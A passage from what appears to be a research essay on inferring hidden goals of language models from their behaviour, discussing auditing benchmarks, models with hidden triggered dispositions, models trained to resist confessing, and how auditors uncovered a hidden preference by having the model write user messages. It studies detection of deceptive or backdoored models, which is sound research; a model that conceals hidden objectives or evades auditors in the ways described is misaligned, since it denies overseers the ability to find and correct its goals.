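The scores are therefore not comparable. Starace and Soule's network chose among four motivations, while an auditor in AuditBench had to work out the hidden behaviour without a list. But the auditor could succeed with a one-line description, which would predict far fewer of the model's actions than a reconstructed game program would.

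Kane and colleagues' experiment agrees most clearly with the theory. A model with a hidden disposition and its control responded alike to 1,000 samples because none of the attacks supplied the trigger. More samples of the same kind probably would not have helped. Training on the examples revealed a difference because it changed the agents, which a tester with only black-box access cannot do.

Starace and Soule's tests with other language models also agree with the theory, in which an inference can fail when the agent lies outside the model class. The networks had learned how Llama 3.1-8B expresses each motivation, and some of what they learned did not carry over to other models.

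Their low accuracy on belief systems may be due to unidentifiability, but the experiment doesn't establish this. An older type of network reached only 24% on the same task, so at least some of the difficulty came from the method of analysis. The prompts may also have failed to produce the intended differences in behaviour. In one example, a corrupt warden offers a Chaotic Evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule found such behaviour widespread and think it probably comes from Llama's safety training. One could test whether two belief systems lead to different policies by putting a character with each in the same situations many times and comparing how often they choose each action. If the frequencies were the same in every situation, no network could tell the characters apart.

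Incomplete recovery in RevengeBench is similarly weak evidence that the games lacked information. When the learner received only short written summaries of the target's behaviour instead of the full game records, GPT-5's average distance in Halite fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell from 0.52 to 0.20. A summary can't contain more evidence about the target than the records it is based on, so the learners with full records must have failed to use some of the evidence they had.

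For the same reason, the success of black-box tools in AuditBench doesn't show that behaviour is more informative than a model's internals. Auditors with internal tools could still chat with the model, so they could obtain everything that auditors with chat alone could. They sometimes did worse because the extra material misled them or took up their time. For instance, models with activations adjusted towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the auditors then followed up.

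AuditBench supports the theory of input design only in part. A wider range of inputs raised the success rate considerably, but mainly for models trained on documents, because plain-text prompts could get these models to reproduce their training documents. A model's own output also sometimes suggested which inputs to try, whereas a combination lock that outputs only "yes" or "no" gives no such clue. When auditors had the model that favours Anthropic's researchers write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, and auditors found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

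The auditing game raises the problem of inferring a goal from a policy. A model that wanted to please reward models would behave the same as one with 47 separate habits wherever only those 47 preferences matter. An auditor who suspected the first explanation could test the other five preferences, which the model had read about but had not been taught to act on in later training. If the model acted on those too, the first explanation would become more likely, but the result would not be conclusive, because AuditBench shows that a model can acquire a habit just by reading about it.
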